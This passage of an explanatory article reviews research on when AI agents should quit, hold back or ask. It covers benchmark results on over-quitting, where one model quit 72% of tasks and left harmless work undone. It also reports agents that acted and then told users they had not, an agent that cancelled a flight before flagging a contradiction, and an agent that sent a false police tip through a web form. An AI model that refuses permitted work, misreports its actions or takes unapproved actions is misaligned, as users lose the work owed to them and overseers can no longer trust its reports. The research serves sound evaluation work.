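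Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for both safety and helpfulness. A safety score of 0 means severe harm is likely, and 3 means almost no risk. Permission alone raised safety by an average of 0.17. The instruction raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The table shows some of the results for the instruction.

| Model | Safety, baseline → instructed | Helpfulness, baseline → instructed | Tasks it quit |
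|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of its tasks and was almost exactly as helpful as before. Its helpfulness had little room to fall because its baseline score was about 1, which means there was only a small chance that the agent had done what the user wanted.

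All 144 tasks contained a gap that could lead to harm, so the experiment does not show how often the models would quit ordinary tasks. If five of a user's next 100 tasks have a dangerous gap, and the agent also quits 72% of the other 95, it leaves about 68 harmless tasks undone. A good agent would quit far fewer of those, but that would not raise its score on this benchmark.

The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 also combines two patterns. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 in helpfulness and gained 0.64 in safety. The six open-weight models became slightly more helpful but gained only about 0.15 in safety. The three Llama models quit at most 8% of their tasks, and their safety hardly changed. An instruction to quit helps only if the model recognizes when it applies and follows it. Model size does not explain the differences in quitting, since Qwen 3 8B quit far more often than the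 larger Qwen 3 32B.

### Newer tests of when to stop

Those 12 models date from 2025 or earlier. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, most of them newer, and also penalized needless stopping. Each of its 263 tasks has two versions that differ in a single detail. In one, the agent should do the job, and in the other, it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always stops scores 0%, as does one that never stops.

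The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models did the task in 80.6% of the cases where they should have, but held back in only 59.1% of the cases where they should have. They were no more likely to refuse tasks that would change something than tasks that only asked for a report.

Some of the problems became apparent only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent received the warning sign in a tool's output and continued. A better detector of unfamiliar situations would not have been enough in these cases, because the agent already had the information.

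When an agent stops also matters. One user gave contradictory instructions for cancelling and rebooking a flight. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, so stopping then left the traveller without a seat. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user it had not.

The newest models in this test were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the results may not hold for later models. Newer models in the Claude and Gemini families held back more reliably, while newer models in the GPT-5 family completed more tasks but held back less reliably.

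### Learning when to ask

Asking for help is often better than quitting because the work can continue. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated human questions. Most of the gaps became apparent only as the agents worked.

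Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the information in advance, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On software engineering tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing details in the database tasks and usually made an assumption instead.

The researchers then trained a model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding it for asking about missing requirements and for avoiding irrelevant questions. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database work and software engineering. This is encouraging evidence that agents can learn a general habit of asking. But the agent couldn't finish these tasks correctly without the missing requirements, whereas an agent that lacks information about a hazard can often finish the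 job without noticing anything wrong.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on the consequences of asking and not asking. They saved an agent's situation at 1,036 decision points and tried each permitted kind of step from there: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The controller learned to predict success, cost and serious errors, and it gave small improvements for three Qwen models. An error counted as serious only if the agent took an irreversible action without the required authorization, so an authorized action that caused some other harm would have counted as safe.

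### Checks that do not depend on the agent's doubt

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents press on partly because of how developers evaluate them. An agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets full marks on a typical benchmark, while one that pauses to ask may get none. They call this "compliance bias". They propose a checkpoint in the software around the agent that examines each tool call before it runs. The checkpoint blocks the call and requests whatever is missing if a required detail is absent, the agent has not confirmed something the action depends on, or the user has not approved a binding commitment.

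The checkpoint blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions in tests on the paper's own 144 scenarios, with models from seven families. Between 75% and 92% of the authorized scenarios remained usable.

Unlike a confidence score, a fixed checkpoint can stop an agent that sees nothing unusual, but somebody has to decide which actions need approval. A rule that covered every form submission would have stopped Claude from sending the false tip to the Philadelphia police, whose form nobody had thought to exclude. Developers could instead require approval for every action not yet classed as safe. That would cover hazards the developers had not listed, as long as the approver can recognize them, but users would have to answer many more questions about harmless actions.
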